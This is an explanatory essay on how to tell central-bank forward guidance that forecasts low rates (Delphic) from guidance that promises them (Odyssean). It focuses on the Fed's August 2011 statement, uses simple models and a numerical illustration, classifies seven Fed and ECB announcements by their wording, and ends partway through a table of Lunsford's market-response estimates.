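# Delphic and Odyssean forward guidance, and how to tell a forecast from a promise

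## Forecasts and promises about interest rates

Forward guidance is what a central bank tells the public about the future course of its interest rate. Central banks have relied on it most when rates were near zero and they had no room to cut. A much-discussed American case dates from 9 August 2011, when the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates for the US Federal Reserve (the Fed), left its rate at 0 to 0.25 percent and gave a date in its guidance for the first time. The Committee wrote in the Federal Reserve's *FOMC statement* (2011) that economic conditions were "likely to warrant" exceptionally low rates "at least through mid-2013". Until then it had spoken only of "an extended period".

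The Fed may have been forecasting two more years of weakness. The rest of the statement supported that reading: growth had been considerably slower than the Committee expected, the risks had increased, and unemployment would fall only gradually. A shop owner who takes the date as a forecast puts off hiring. But the Fed may instead have been promising two years of cheap credit to help the economy, which would give the same shop owner a reason to borrow and expand. Reporters differed that same day. Crutsinger (2011), in *Fed to keep interest rate near zero for 2 years*, wrote for the Associated Press that the Fed had "sketched a dim outlook". The Los Angeles Times' *Dow soars 429 points after Fed makes new pledge on rates* (2011) described a pledge that had energized investors, and Treasury & Risk's *Fed to keep record low rates* (2011) also described a pledge, made "in a bid to revive the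 flagging recovery".

Share prices also moved in both directions. According to MPR News' *Dow soars 429 points on Fed statement* (2011), the Dow Jones index fell by as much as 205 points after the statement came out at 2:15, then closed 429.92 points up. The yield on ten-year government bonds, 2.34 percent at Monday's close, briefly fell to a record low of 2.03 percent. In Knowledge at Wharton's *The Fed Launches a Wall Street Roller Coaster*, the finance professor Jeremy Siegel attributed the fall in shares to the Fed's grim assessment and the rally to the two-year hold, which had pushed bond yields so low that investors went back to stocks. His explanation is hard to check, because the Dow had lost 634 points the day before, after Standard & Poor's downgraded US government debt, and might have swung anyway. The fall in bond yields doesn't show whether investors took the statement as a forecast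 or a promise, since those who expect the Fed to hold its rate down will accept a lower yield whatever they think its reason is.

### Why a rate two years away matters today

The policy rate is the short-term interest rate that a central bank sets. In the United States it is the federal funds rate, at which banks lend to one another overnight. But a family buying a house or a firm building a plant borrows for years, and the lender considers what it could earn by making a series of short-term loans over the same period. A long-term rate is therefore roughly the average of the short-term rates that lenders expect, plus something for risk. If they expect a policy rate of 0 percent this year and 2 percent next year, a two-year loan will cost about 1 percent a year. If the central bank persuades them that next year's rate will also be 0, the loan becomes cheaper today, even though the current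 policy rate has not changed.

What people expect depends in turn on how they think the bank behaves. Economists summarize its habits in a policy rule, also called a reaction function. A simple one, in the style of the rule that John Taylor proposed in 1993, looks like this:

$$i = r + \pi + a(\pi - \bar{\pi}) - b(u - \bar{u})$$

Here *i* is the policy rate, *r* is the normal interest rate after inflation, π is inflation and *u* is unemployment. The bars mark the inflation target and the normal level of unemployment, and *a* and *b* are positive numbers for how strongly the bank reacts. High inflation raises the rate and high unemployment lowers it. The formula is an estimate of what the Fed usually does, and no law requires the Fed to follow one.

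In a deep slump, the formula can give a rate that no central bank can set. Charles Evans, who was president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and voted for the August 2011 statement, gave an example in *The Future of Odyssean and Delphic Guidance* (2017). In the summer of 2010, core inflation was below 1.5 percent, unemployment was near 10 percent, and the Taylor rule put the policy rate at roughly −5 percent. But people can hold cash, which pays zero interest, so cutting the rate below some level near zero, called the lower bound, achieves nothing useful. A bank that follows its rule will keep its rate there until the formula gives a positive number again, and then raise it. Economists call that first rise liftoff. Until then, the bank can still try to lower the rates people expect in the future by persuading them that liftoff is further off than they thought.

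Researchers can partly measure whether forward guidance has succeeded. Investors trade futures contracts that pay out according to short-term rates in a coming month or quarter, and the prices show roughly what rates they expect. The policy surprise is the change in those expected rates in a short window around an announcement. Refet Gürkaynak, Brian Sack and Eric Swanson used windows of 30 and 60 minutes, so that little besides the announcement could have moved the prices. Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, had to use whole days for most of their work. Both groups separated the part of the surprise that moves the current rate from the part that moves only expected future rates, called the path factor. The path factor affects borrowers, since yields on long-dated corporate bonds rose by about a third of a percentage point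 when it rose by one point.

An announcement counts as a surprise only to the extent that investors did not already expect it. By August 2011 they already expected rates to stay low for a long time. Staff charts in the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee August 9, 2011 Presentation Materials* (2011) showed that the expected path of rates had fallen again since June, and in CBS News' *Stocks sink, then soar after Fed statement* an analyst at Deutsche Bank doubted that the date would add much. The sharp fall in bond yields suggests that it did add something. The method cannot show whether investors changed their minds because they now expected a weaker economy or a more accommodative Fed.

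### The oracle and the mast

Jeffrey Campbell, Charles Evans, Jonas Fisher and Alejandro Justiniano, all then at the Chicago Fed, named the two possibilities in the 2012 paper. They define Delphic guidance as a public forecast of the economy and of "likely or intended monetary policy actions" that does not commit the bank to a course. It is named after the oracle at Delphi, who told visitors what was coming. Odyssean guidance publicly commits the bank, as Odysseus committed himself to staying aboard his ship by having himself tied to the mast.

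Campbell and colleagues explain in a footnote that they don't use "Delphic" to mean ambiguous, though many readers assume the word has its everyday sense of "obscure". A central bank that plainly says it foresees a weak economy and an interest rate of zero until 2013 has given Delphic guidance.

Delphic guidance includes statements about what a central bank intends to do. A bank may sincerely plan to keep its rate at zero, and say so publicly, without promising to do it. Similarly, a friend who mentions that she plans to take the six o'clock train has told the truth about her intentions but hasn't promised to be on it. If she comes later, her host may be annoyed but can't accuse her of breaking a promise. So sincerity cannot be the test of whether a statement is Odyssean.

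In the Chicago Fed's *Macroeconomic Effects of FOMC Forward Guidance*, a 2012 talk, Evans drew the distinction more sharply than the paper had, saying that Odyssean guidance commits the Fed to future deviations from its policy rule. Even a firmly worded promise to keep the rate at zero while unemployment stays at 9 percent and inflation stays low is not Odyssean if the rule would give zero in those conditions anyway, since the bank would never be tempted to break it. Delphic guidance changes the inflation and unemployment that people expect to go into the rule's formula, while Odyssean guidance adds a term to the formula, a deviation that the public learns of now and the bank applies later.

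This gives a way to test the August 2011 date, by working out when the rule would have brought liftoff and checking whether the Fed had named a later time. Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko did so within months, in VoxEU's *What does Fed's language about 2013 mean*. They estimated the Fed's rule from its staff's forecasts and its decisions between 1982 and 2005, then applied it to private forecasts for 2012 and 2013. The predicted rate turned positive in mid to late 2012 but stayed under 0.25 percent, within the Fed's existing target range, until the end of 2013. On that estimate, the Fed's announcement was consistent with its past behavior. The result depends on the rule, and theirs came from years in which the Fed's rate was never at the lower bound. Under a rule that raised rates sooner, the same date could count as a departure.

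Usage has since loosened. In 2017, Evans himself said that he was going beyond the technical definitions. He used "Delphic" for communication within a framework that the public already understands, and "Odyssean" for the unfamiliar commitments of a crisis. Money and Banking's *Thoughts on the FOMC's Monetary Policy Strategy Review* treats commitment as a matter of degree. That seems to describe how central bankers talk, but the stricter definition is still more useful for working out how a statement should affect the economy, because it is based on whether the bank will act differently from usual.

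### A promise the bank will want to break

Odysseus knows that the Sirens' song will make him want to leave the ship, and that leaving would kill him. So he has the crew tie him up before they come within earshot. When he hears the song, he wants to go, but the rope keeps him aboard.

Suppose a central bank in a slump promises to keep its rate at zero for some time after the economy has recovered, longer than its policy rule prescribes, and so to allow a boom. People who believe the promise expect higher incomes and somewhat higher prices later, so they spend more now, when the economy needs the spending. Once the economy has recovered, that extra spending has already happened and the bank can't change it. The boom, and the inflation that may come with it, are still ahead, so at that point a bank that cares about inflation would do best to raise the rate immediately.

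Economists call this time inconsistency. A plan that was best when the bank announced it is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott first studied the problem in 1977. Campbell and colleagues add that by then the public will also want the bank to break its promise, so nobody will insist that it keep it. If people foresee this from the start, they won't believe the promise, and it won't ease the slump.

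The Fed has no equivalent of the rope that bound Odysseus to the mast, because its Committee votes afresh at every meeting. In August 2011 it directed the New York Fed to carry out its policy "until it was instructed otherwise", and it was due to meet again six weeks later. Only the Fed's reputation is left to hold it to a promise. People will discount the next promise of a bank that breaks one, and fear of that loss may keep the Fed to its word when the boom comes. On the day of the August announcement, Siegel predicted that the Fed would have to "renege on their pledge" and that its credibility would suffer.

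Events never tested whether the Fed's mid-2013 date was a forecast or a promise. The policy rate stayed at the lower bound until December 2015, but the economy continued to disappoint into 2012, so a central bank that had only made a forecast would probably also have held its rate through mid-2013. Only a strong recovery before then could have revealed the difference. Money and Banking's commentators see a real test in 2021 and 2022, when they say the Fed was slow to raise rates, even after events had made its commitments obsolete, because it was anxious to preserve the credibility of those commitments. If they are right, concern for its reputation can strongly constrain a central bank, and can do considerable harm when a promise turns out badly.

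### What the Fed meant, wrote and conveyed

Whether the Fed made a forecast or a promise in August 2011 depends on whether we consider what the Committee meant, what its words meant, or what the audience understood, because these did not all agree.

According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2011), most members thought that the worsening outlook called for a response, and the majority chose a more explicit date as a measured way to give the economy more support. Yet most also regarded the date as a "conditional expectation", and some noted that it left the Committee free to act earlier or later. A wish to stimulate the economy does not make guidance Odyssean, because an honest forecast could bring long-term rates down without any promise if investors had been expecting rates to rise sooner than the Committee was.

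Saphir and Dunsmuir (2017), in *Yellen had 'super risky' proposal for Fed's 2011 low-rate vow*, found in the transcripts that Janet Yellen, then vice chair, had asked for a stronger statement. She wanted a state-contingent vow, tied to a condition as well as to the calendar. According to the version of the Reuters story in Business Recorder, rates would stay low until unemployment, then about 9 percent, had fallen to 7.5 percent. Three members voted against even the milder wording. Three days later, one of them explained his dissent in *Statement by Narayana Kocherlakota on Dissenting Vote at August 9, 2011, Meeting* (Kocherlakota, 2011), calling the decision "a significant policy step". Another, Charles Plosser, feared that people would take the date to mean that policy no longer depended on the economy.

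The wording is that of a forecast. The Committee "currently anticipates" that conditions are "likely to warrant" low rates, but it does not promise to keep them low if conditions improve. In a comment printed with the paper by Campbell and colleagues, the economist Michael Woodford made the general point that the Fed had so far only predicted its own rate and had never indicated a change in its policy rule. Its audience could therefore always attribute the prediction to a gloomier view of the economy. He saw no evidence that the Fed would fail if it did announce such a change, which it had hardly tried to do.

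Professionals, like the newspapers, disagreed about what the Fed meant. Paul Krugman, whom Coibion and Gorodnichenko quote, thought the Fed had merely said that "if the economy stays weak, rates will stay low". The forecasting firm Macroeconomic Advisers thought the Fed was easing policy through communication and called the move "unprecedented and very effective". Evans gave conflicting accounts of how people had interpreted the Fed's dates. In 2012, when the Committee had already moved the date to late 2014, he said that most market analyses seemed to interpret such dates as Delphic. Five years later, he remembered that people in August 2011 had inferred that the Fed had committed itself until mid-2013.

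## What each reading implies for spending and prices

Years before the Fed gave its 2011 date, economists trying to explain why Japan was stuck in a slump worked out what a promise of low rates should do. Their equations also show what happens when people mistake the promise for a forecast.

### The argument for promising low rates

By 1998 the Japanese economy had been stagnant for seven years. Short-term interest rates had been below 1 percent since 1995, and the Bank of Japan claimed that it could do no more. Krugman (1998) argued in *It's Baaack* that when bonds pay no interest, people are as happy to hold cash as bonds, so they keep the cash that the central bank pays them for their bonds. Creating more money then raises spending only if people expect the increase to last and therefore to raise prices later. Krugman thought that the Japanese public expected the bank to "revert to type"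 and stabilize prices as soon as it could. He therefore proposed that the bank "credibly promise to be irresponsible" and let prices rise.

Expected inflation helps because it makes saving less attractive. If prices rise 4 percent over the next year, money saved at zero interest will buy about 4 percent less by then, so a household that needs a new car soon does better to buy it now. Krugman (2021), in *Its baaack*, later described the promise as a shift in the central bank's objectives. That is close to what Evans meant by a deviation from the policy rule, although Krugman's promise was about future prices rather than future interest rates.

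Kunio Okina, who directed a research institute at the Bank of Japan, said that with interest rates already at zero, a 2 percent inflation target "wouldn't carry much credibility". Eggertsson and Woodford (2003) quote his objection in *The Zero Bound on Interest Rates and Optimal Monetary Policy* and propose that the central bank instead promise to hold its short-term rate at zero for some time after the slump. The bank can more obviously keep this promise, because it sets that rate itself but influences prices only indirectly. People may doubt that it will want to keep the promise, but they have no reason to doubt that it can. Eggertsson and Woodford also argue that the promise would raise spending even if nobody expected more inflation.

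### How a later rate affects spending today

Their argument rests on an equation for spending. With expectations written simply as next quarter's values, it is:

$$x_t = x_{t+1} - \sigma\,(i_t - \pi_{t+1} - r^n_t)$$

Here *x* is the percentage by which spending is above or below normal, *i* is the policy rate, and π is inflation. The natural rate of interest, *rⁿ*, is the interest rate after inflation that keeps spending at its normal level. It can be negative in a slump, when people want to save so much that they would spend normally only if their savings lost value after inflation. The positive number σ measures how strongly people change the timing of their spending when interest rates change.

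People spend about as much this quarter as they expect to spend next quarter, but less if the interest rate is higher than the economy needs. Households prefer a steady standard of living, so those that expect a good income next year spend some of it now. A high interest rate discourages this by rewarding those that wait.

Next quarter's spending depends in the same way on the quarter after it, and so on until spending is normal again. Spending today therefore depends on every gap between the policy rate and the needed rate from now until then. A quarter of unusually cheap credit two years from now raises spending then, which raises expected income and spending in the quarter before, and in each earlier quarter back to the present.

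### An illustration with six and eight quarters

This example uses hypothetical numbers. Prices are fixed, so inflation is zero, and σ is 1. Eggertsson and Woodford use 0.5, which would halve every result. The economy needs an interest rate of −0.5 percent a quarter during a slump of *T* quarters, and +0.5 percent afterwards. The bank keeps its policy rate at zero until liftoff in quarter *L*, counting the current quarter as quarter 0, and from then on sets the rate the economy needs.

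In each quarter of the slump, the policy rate is half a point higher than the economy needs, and this takes 0.5 percent off today's spending. The whole slump therefore takes off 0.5*T*. If the bank waits beyond the end of the slump, its rate is half a point lower than the economy needs in each of the *L* − *T* quarters until liftoff, and each of them adds 0.5 percent. After liftoff there is no gap. Adding these up gives:

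$$x_0 = -0.5\,T + 0.5\,(L - T) = 0.5\,(L - 2T)$$

Suppose the public at first expects the slump to last six quarters and the bank to raise its rate as soon as the slump ends. Then *T* and *L* are both 6, and spending is 3 percent below normal. Now the bank announces that liftoff will come in quarter 8.

A Delphic reader assumes that the bank will raise its rate when the slump ends, as it usually does. If liftoff is in quarter 8, the reader infers that the slump will last eight quarters. That means the interest rate will be too high for two more quarters, and spending falls to 4 percent below normal.

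An Odyssean reader still expects the slump to end after six quarters, and concludes that the bank will keep its rate at zero for two quarters of the recovery. The slump still lowers spending by 3 percent, but the two quarters of cheap credit add 1 percent, so spending rises to 2 percent below normal.

The equation also gives the spending that each reader expects in later quarters, in percent above or below normal:

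| Quarter | Before the announcement | Delphic reading | Odyssean reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −4 | −2 |
| 2 | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Odyssean reader expects a small boom around quarter 6, which the bank will be tempted to prevent when the time comes. *Managing a Liquidity Trap* (Werning, 2012) finds the same pattern under the best policy in a more general model, with output starting below its efficient level and later rising above it.

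A boom is also a departure from normal, so there is a limit to how much a bank should promise. Eggertsson and Woodford assume that the harm from a gap in spending grows with its square. The squared gaps in the illustration, added up over all quarters, total 22.75 with no promise, 9 with liftoff in quarter 8 and 8.25 with liftoff in quarter 9. With liftoff in quarter 10, the total rises to 12.25 because the boom is too big.

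In Eggertsson and Woodford's simulation, prices can move and nobody knows how long the slump will last. The needed interest rate drops to −2 percent a year, and each quarter it has a one in ten chance of returning to its normal 4 percent. If the bank aims for zero inflation and raises its rate as soon as the slump ends, output falls 14 percent below normal and prices fall at 10 percent a year. The damage is so great because borrowing is expensive even at a zero interest rate when people expect prices to fall. A bank avoids most of this damage if people believe its promise to keep the rate at zero for a while after the slump ends. If the slump lasts 15 quarters, the bank keeps its rate at zero for five more and accepts inflation of only a few tenths of a percent a year.

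All of this requires an Odyssean reading. Under a Delphic reading, *T* always equals *L*, so spending today is −0.5*L*, and each quarter the bank adds to its promise lowers spending today by another half a percent. *Forward Guidance and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Andrade, Gaballo and colleagues, 2018) models this contrast and includes audiences split between the two readings. In one example, the slump lasts 12 quarters and the bank names quarter 17 for liftoff. People who read this as a promise expect a boom after quarter 12, while those who read it as a forecast expect the slump to last five quarters longer than it will.

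### What should happen to forecasts and share prices

Both readers in the illustration now expect a policy rate of zero until quarter 8. Because of cases like this, Andrade and colleagues call it misleading to judge forward guidance only by the fall in expected rates. To tell the readings apart, we have to look at which other expectations changed. The table shows what should accompany a fall in expected rates.

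| | Delphic reading | Odyssean reading | How firm the signs are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected inflation | Falls | Rises | Firm if weak demand is the cause of the slump |
| Unemployment forecasts | Rise | Fall | Firm if the public already knows the policy rule |
| Growth forecasts | Fall | Rise | For the near future only; later they reverse |
| Share prices | Rise or fall | Rise | The Delphic sign depends on profits and risk |

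The signs for inflation come from a second equation in Eggertsson and Woodford, in which firms set prices according to present demand and the inflation they expect next:

$$\pi_t = \kappa x_t + \beta\,\pi_{t+1}$$

The number κ is small and positive, and β is just below 1. (Their version also has a term for cost shocks.) Working forward as before shows that inflation today is roughly κ times the sum of all the spending gaps to come, as the blog post *For macroeconomists* also points out. In the illustration, the gaps add up to −10.5 before the announcement, −18 under the Delphic reading and −3 under the Odyssean one. With their κ of 0.02, inflation would be about −0.21, −0.36 and −0.06 percent a quarter. Through the first equation, the changes in inflation would then push spending further in the direction it was already going.

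Unemployment isn't in either equation, but firms that sell less need fewer workers. How many fewer varies by country. Krugman estimated that Japan needed about 6 percentage points of extra growth to lower unemployment by one point, roughly three times as much as the United States.

Growth forecasts are harder to use. The Delphic reader expects lower spending now but a return to normal by quarter 8, so expected growth between quarters 4 and 8 rises from 1 percent before the announcement to 2 percent, while the Odyssean reader expects no growth over the same year. A forecaster who becomes more pessimistic about the economy may therefore raise the growth forecast for next year. Unemployment forecasts avoid this problem because a Delphic reading raises them in every quarter until liftoff.

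These signs also assume that the news is about demand. If the central bank follows its policy rule as usual, someone who expects a lower rate must also expect lower inflation, higher unemployment or a lower normal interest rate. Weak demand lowers inflation and raises unemployment. A jump in costs could raise both inflation and unemployment, in which case the rule might not prescribe low rates.

A Delphic reader may also learn something about the bank itself. Suppose people already expected the slump to last eight quarters, but feared that the bank would raise its rate to 0.5 percent in quarter 6. The rate would then be one point too high in each of the slump's last two quarters, and spending today would be 5 percent below normal. When the bank says that liftoff will come in quarter 8, spending rises to 4 percent below normal, even though the bank is describing its usual behavior and has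 made no promise. A rise in spending forecasts therefore does not prove an Odyssean reading. Campbell and colleagues used a related standard in their tests. They reasoned that if the public knew as much about the economy as the Fed did, forecasts would move as they do after a pure change in policy. The statistically significant movements they measured before the crisis were in the opposite direction.

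Share prices are the weakest evidence of the four because they can rise under either reading. Eggertsson and Woodford note that expected short-term rates affect asset prices generally, and a lower expected rate makes future profits worth more today. An Odyssean reader also expects higher profits, so shares should rise unless investors worry about inflation or risk. A Delphic reader expects lower profits, though perhaps only temporarily. In the illustration, two extra quarters at zero make every dividend after quarter 8 worth about 1 percent more, and two years of poor profits take little off a share's value. Shares could therefore rise even on bad news, unless investors expect lasting damage or demand more compensation for risk.

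Standard models greatly exaggerate the effect of distant promises. Del Negro, Giannoni and Patterson (2023), in *The Forward Guidance Puzzle*, found that guidance raised expected output and inflation, but the increases such models imply are 28 times larger for output and 8 times larger for inflation. If people respond less to distant interest rates, the changes in the illustration shrink but keep the same direction.

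### Two banks that look alike until liftoff

In normal times, a central bank that expects weak demand can cut its rate immediately, and observers can compare the new rate with the policy rule to see whether policy is looser than usual. At the lower bound, they can't tell from the current rate whether the bank plans to depart from the rule. In the summer of 2010, a bank that meant to follow the Taylor rule and one that meant to depart from it later would both have set their rates at zero.

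The confusion seems worst at the lower bound, where the current rate does not help resolve it. Andrade and colleagues go further and say that it can arise only there, because elsewhere a bank can cut its rate today and gains nothing by promising to depart from its rule. That is true of the kind of shock in their model, but Eggertsson and Woodford think that commitments about future policy are useful in normal times as well, and Campbell and colleagues found signs of Delphic readings well before the Fed's rate reached zero.

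In the illustration, people could not tell a promise from a forecast by watching the bank's rate from quarter 0 to quarter 5. The bank could not reveal its intentions early by moving the rate, because it could only raise it, and that would deepen the slump. The state of the economy would not reliably show the difference either. If most people take the Delphic view, spending drops to 4 percent below normal, which could easily look like confirmation that the outlook was bad.

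Delphic and Odyssean banks act differently once the slump ends. If it ends in quarter 6, a Delphic bank sees that its forecast was too pessimistic and raises its rate, while an Odyssean bank keeps its promise and holds its rate at zero during the recovery. If the slump continues in quarter 6, both banks stay at zero, and people have to wait longer to learn which kind of bank they have. Andrade and colleagues assume that an Odyssean bank commits to some extra time at zero after the slump, however long the slump lasts. If the slump lasted eight quarters and the bank had promised two more, it would raise its rate in quarter 10, whereas a Delphic bank would raise its rate in quarter 8.

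## Classifying an announcement from its wording

A central bank's actions may not show for years whether it made a forecast or a promise, so people look for the answer in the words of its announcement. Five questions help:

1. In the clause about the interest rate, is the subject "conditions" or "the Committee"?
2. Is the verb one of expectation, such as "anticipates", or one of decision, such as "will"?
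3. Does the bank name a departure from its policy rule?
4. Does it state the conditions for ending the low rate?
5. Does it explain what happens if it changes its mind?

A bank that writes that conditions will probably warrant a low rate is attributing the rate to the economy, so it can raise the rate without breaking its word if the economy improves. "We will keep the rate low" makes a later increase harder to justify, but people also use "will" for forecasts, as in "it will rain tomorrow", and a bank can firmly state what its rule would have it do anyway. So whether the bank is departing from its rule matters more than the grammar. If the bank gives conditions for ending the low rate, readers can compare its plan with its rule and later check whether it kept to the plan. A bank that also explains how it would answer for a change of mind evidently considers itself bound, since nobody has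 to answer for revising a forecast in good faith.

A plain promise would look like this invented example: "We will keep our rate at zero until unemployment is below 6 percent, although we would normally raise it at 7 percent. If we raise it sooner, we will explain in public why we broke this promise." Neither the Fed nor the European Central Bank (ECB) was this direct in any of the seven announcements below.

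### Seven announcements

In August 2003 the Federal Reserve (2003) held its rate at 1 percent and worried that inflation might fall too low. "In these circumstances", it wrote, the Committee "believes that policy accommodation can be maintained for a considerable period". Policy accommodation here means low interest rates, and "can" describes what the circumstances allow without promising anything. Some reporters made the statement stronger. *U.S. Holds Key Interest Rate At 1958 Low*, an Agence France-Presse story in IndustryWeek, said the Fed had promised to keep the rate down. The line under the headline of *Fed Leaves Rate at 45-Year Low* (Petruno, 2003) reported the Fed as saying that it "will maintain this policy stance". When the Committee repeated the sentence in September, CNNMoney (2003) wrote more cautiously that the Fed was "likely to hold" rates down.

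The Federal Reserve's statement of December 2008 is closest to a pure forecast. The Fed anticipated that "weak economic conditions are likely to warrant exceptionally low levels of the federal funds ...". But it had just said it would "employ all available tools" to revive growth, and it introduced the forecast with "in particular", as though the forecast were one of those tools.

The August 2011 statement kept the same construction but added a date and the word "currently". It also cited idle workers and factories and a subdued outlook for inflation, instead of just calling conditions "weak". In its report to Congress the next February, the Federal Reserve (2012) explained that the path had seemed appropriate "in light of most members' outlook for the economy", which is how one would explain a forecast.

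In January 2012 the Federal Reserve (2012) moved the date in its guidance to late 2014 and added a sentence before the existing one: "To support a stronger economic recovery", the Committee "expects to maintain a highly accommodative stance". The new sentence presents the low rate as something the Committee is doing for a purpose, while the old one still presents it as warranted by conditions. CNNMoney's *Fed to keep rates low until 2014* (2012) described the guidance both as an expectation and as an extension of the Fed's "original pledge".

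The Fed went further in September 2012, when it said it expected easy policy to remain appropriate for a considerable time after the recovery strengthened, and moved the date to mid-2015. In December it replaced the date with thresholds. The Committee anticipated that a rate near zero would remain appropriate at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5 percent, provided that it projected inflation of no more than 2.5 percent one to two years ahead and the public's longer-term inflation expectations stayed steady. In July 2013, the ECB's Governing Council said it expected its rates to stay at their present level or lower for an extended period, citing the weak economy and the subdued inflation outlook.

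| Announcement | Subject of the clause on rates | Verb | Departure from the rule | Condition for ending | Likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed, Aug. 2003 | Low rates | Can continue | Not named | None | Delphic |
| Fed, Dec. 2008 | Weak conditions | Likely to warrant | Not named | None | Delphic |
| Fed, Aug. 2011 | Conditions | Likely to warrant | Not named | A date, as a minimum | Delphic |
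| Fed, Jan. 2012 | The Committee, then conditions | Expects to maintain; likely to warrant | Not named | A date, as a minimum | Delphic, with some doubt |
| Fed, Sept. 2012 | Easy policy | Expected to remain appropriate | Hinted at | Some time after the recovery strengthens; a date | Unclear |
| Fed, Dec. 2012 | The low rate | Anticipated to remain appropriate | Not named | Unemployment and inflation | Depends on the rule |
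| ECB, July 2013 | ECB rates | Expected to stay low | Not named | None | Delphic |

Neither bank explained in any of these statements how it would be held accountable if it changed its mind, so the table has no column for this.

The word "after" in the September 2012 announcement hints at a promise. A bank that says it will keep its rate low after the recovery has strengthened seems to be promising the extra period of zero interest rates that Eggertsson and Woodford recommended. But the policy rule responds to the level of unemployment, which can stay high long after growth picks up. Unemployment was still about 8 percent, so a bank that was only following its rule might have written the same sentence.

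### What the wording leaves open

The wording of the December 2012 thresholds does not show whether they were Delphic or Odyssean, even though the Fed gave numbers. Suppose unemployment has just reached 6.5 percent and inflation is at its 2 percent target. In the policy rule given earlier, let the normal interest rate after inflation be 2 percent and normal unemployment 5.5 percent, and let the bank lower its rate by one point for each extra point of unemployment. The rule then gives 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 percent. A bank still at zero would be far below its rule, and the guidance would be Odyssean if the bank had committed itself to it. If the normal interest rate is instead 0 and the bank reacts twice as strongly to unemployment, the rule gives 0 + 2 − 2 = 0. The bank would then be at zero anyway, and the same wording would be Delphic.

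Campbell and colleagues had the same difficulty with "late 2014". They wrote that it could be a credible promise or a description of what the Fed's rule would prescribe if the forecasts of a sluggish economy came true. One of the four, Evans, regularly attended the Committee's meetings, and they admitted in a footnote that it might be tempting to ask him. They limited themselves to what an outsider could learn from public information, and in the second part of their paper they worked out what would follow if the phrase were a promise.

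A central bank can plan to depart from its usual rule without committing itself to do so, as the Federal Reserve did in August 2003. *Policy Language and Information Effects in the Early Days of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (Lunsford, 2019) reviews the minutes and transcripts from that year. According to the minutes, the Committee wanted to keep policy easy for longer than it usually had when the economy was picking up speed. The statement did not mention this departure from the rule. But the minutes also record that the Committee "could not commit itself to a particular policy course", and at the September meeting one member, Donald Kohn, called the statement's guidance sentence "more of a semi-commitment". The public could not read the minutes until weeks after the statement.

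Investors may also infer a policy change from wording that does not mention one. Femia, Friedman and Sack (2013), in *The Effects of Policy Guidance on Perceptions of the Fed's Reaction Function*, studied how markets responded to the Fed's dates and thresholds. They concluded that market participants had learned something about the policy rule itself and had come to expect the Fed to wait for lower unemployment before raising rates. Yet by the questions above, the dated statements were forecasts, at least on the surface.

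Comparing successive statements can help where a single one does not. In August 2003 the Committee based its guidance on the risk that inflation would fall too low. By December it judged this risk almost equal to the risk of rising inflation, according to the texts collected in *Online Appendices for Policy Language and Information Effects in the Early Days* (Lunsford, 2020). It still kept the phrase "considerable period", but now justified it by low inflation and slack in the economy. A forecaster whose reason for expecting low rates has weakened would normally expect them to end sooner. A bank that keeps its guidance unchanged when the outlook improves may therefore be doing more than forecasting, although it may just be reluctant to change a phrase that investors watch.

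Woodford took up the problem again at the Jackson Hole conference of central bankers in August 2012, warning that guidance might do harm if people read it as a gloomier forecast. He wanted the Fed to explain how it would decide when to raise its rate, so that people could see how the decision would differ from its usual one. Plosser, who had opposed the first date as a Committee member, complained in March 2014 that the Committee had still not made clear whether it only wanted to inform people about its likely decisions or wanted to commit itself to easier policy than usual. He and Woodford disagreed about whether such a commitment was wise, but both thought the public could not tell whether the Fed had made one.

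### Why a committee may prefer unclear wording

The Fed may have left the matter unsettled partly because members with opposed views of policy could accept the mid-2013 sentence. Richard Fisher, Kocherlakota and Plosser had voted against the statement that introduced the date. They dissented again in September 2011 because they "did not support additional policy accommodation" (statement copied on ForexLive), while Evans voted with the majority. In November all three voted for a statement that contained the sentence, and the only dissenter was Evans, who wanted the Fed to do more (Federal Reserve, 2011). Members vote on the whole decision, so these votes don't prove that they interpreted the sentence differently. But someone who expected two weak years could vote for it as an honest forecast, and someone who wanted to encourage borrowing could hope that the public would hear a promise.

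A more explicit promise would have forced policymakers to agree on how much inflation to tolerate and for how long. Evans had proposed a similar promise in 2010, to hold the rate at zero until prices caught up with a trend rising at 2 percent a year. The proposal "didn't gain any traction", he recalled in 2017, and he concluded that Delphic guidance is the kind most likely to win a consensus because it is close to normal procedure. He also described the December 2012 thresholds as not very far from the familiar framework. In 2011 he had proposed a stronger policy, a pledge not to raise the rate until unemployment fell below 7 percent or expected inflation rose above 3 percent.

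A forecast also leaves the Committee free to respond to surprises, and its future members free to disagree with the present ones. But the Committee loses some control over what its audience believes. Campbell and colleagues warned that communication frictions make the response of markets unpredictable even to the Fed. An ambiguous sentence may be easy for the Committee to agree on, but if people misread it, it can push spending in a direction that no member wanted.

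### Whether different wording changes the reading

The best test of this comes from the Fed's change of language in 2003. From February 2000 to June 2003, the Committee described only the risks to the economy in the forward-looking part of its statements, and deliberately avoided any direct signal about its interest rate. From August 2003 it added guidance about policy, starting with the phrase "considerable period". Lunsford (2020, *American Economic Review*) compares how investors and forecasters responded in the two periods.

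The 2019 draft has the details. Lunsford used 28 scheduled meetings from the first period and 23 from the second, which ended in May 2006. For each meeting, he took the prices of interest-rate futures from ten minutes before the statement to twenty minutes after it, and worked out how far investors had changed the rates they expected after the next three meetings. He averaged these changes and removed the part that he could predict from the surprise in the current rate. The remainder is his version of the path factor. He then estimated:

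$$\Delta y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \gamma m + e$$

Here Δ*y* is the change in share prices or another variable he studied, *x* is the surprise in the current rate, *m* is the path surprise, γ is how strongly *y* responds to *m*, and *e* is everything else. He used the change over the day of the meeting for share prices and the change over the month for economic forecasts.

The table shows his estimates restated as the effect of a 0.1 percentage point fall in the expected path of rates. Standard errors, which measure each estimate's uncertainty, are in brackets.

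| Response to a lower expected path | Outlook only, 2000–2003 | Outlook and policy, 2003–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices (S&P 500), percent | −0.99 (0.43) | +2.33 (0.65) |
| Expected share volatility (VIX index), points | +0.22 (0.40) | −2.08 (0.59) |
| Growth forecast, percentage points | −0.14 (0.05) | +0.08 (0.09) |
| Inflation forecast, percentage points | −0.03 (0.03) | +0.04 (0.06) |
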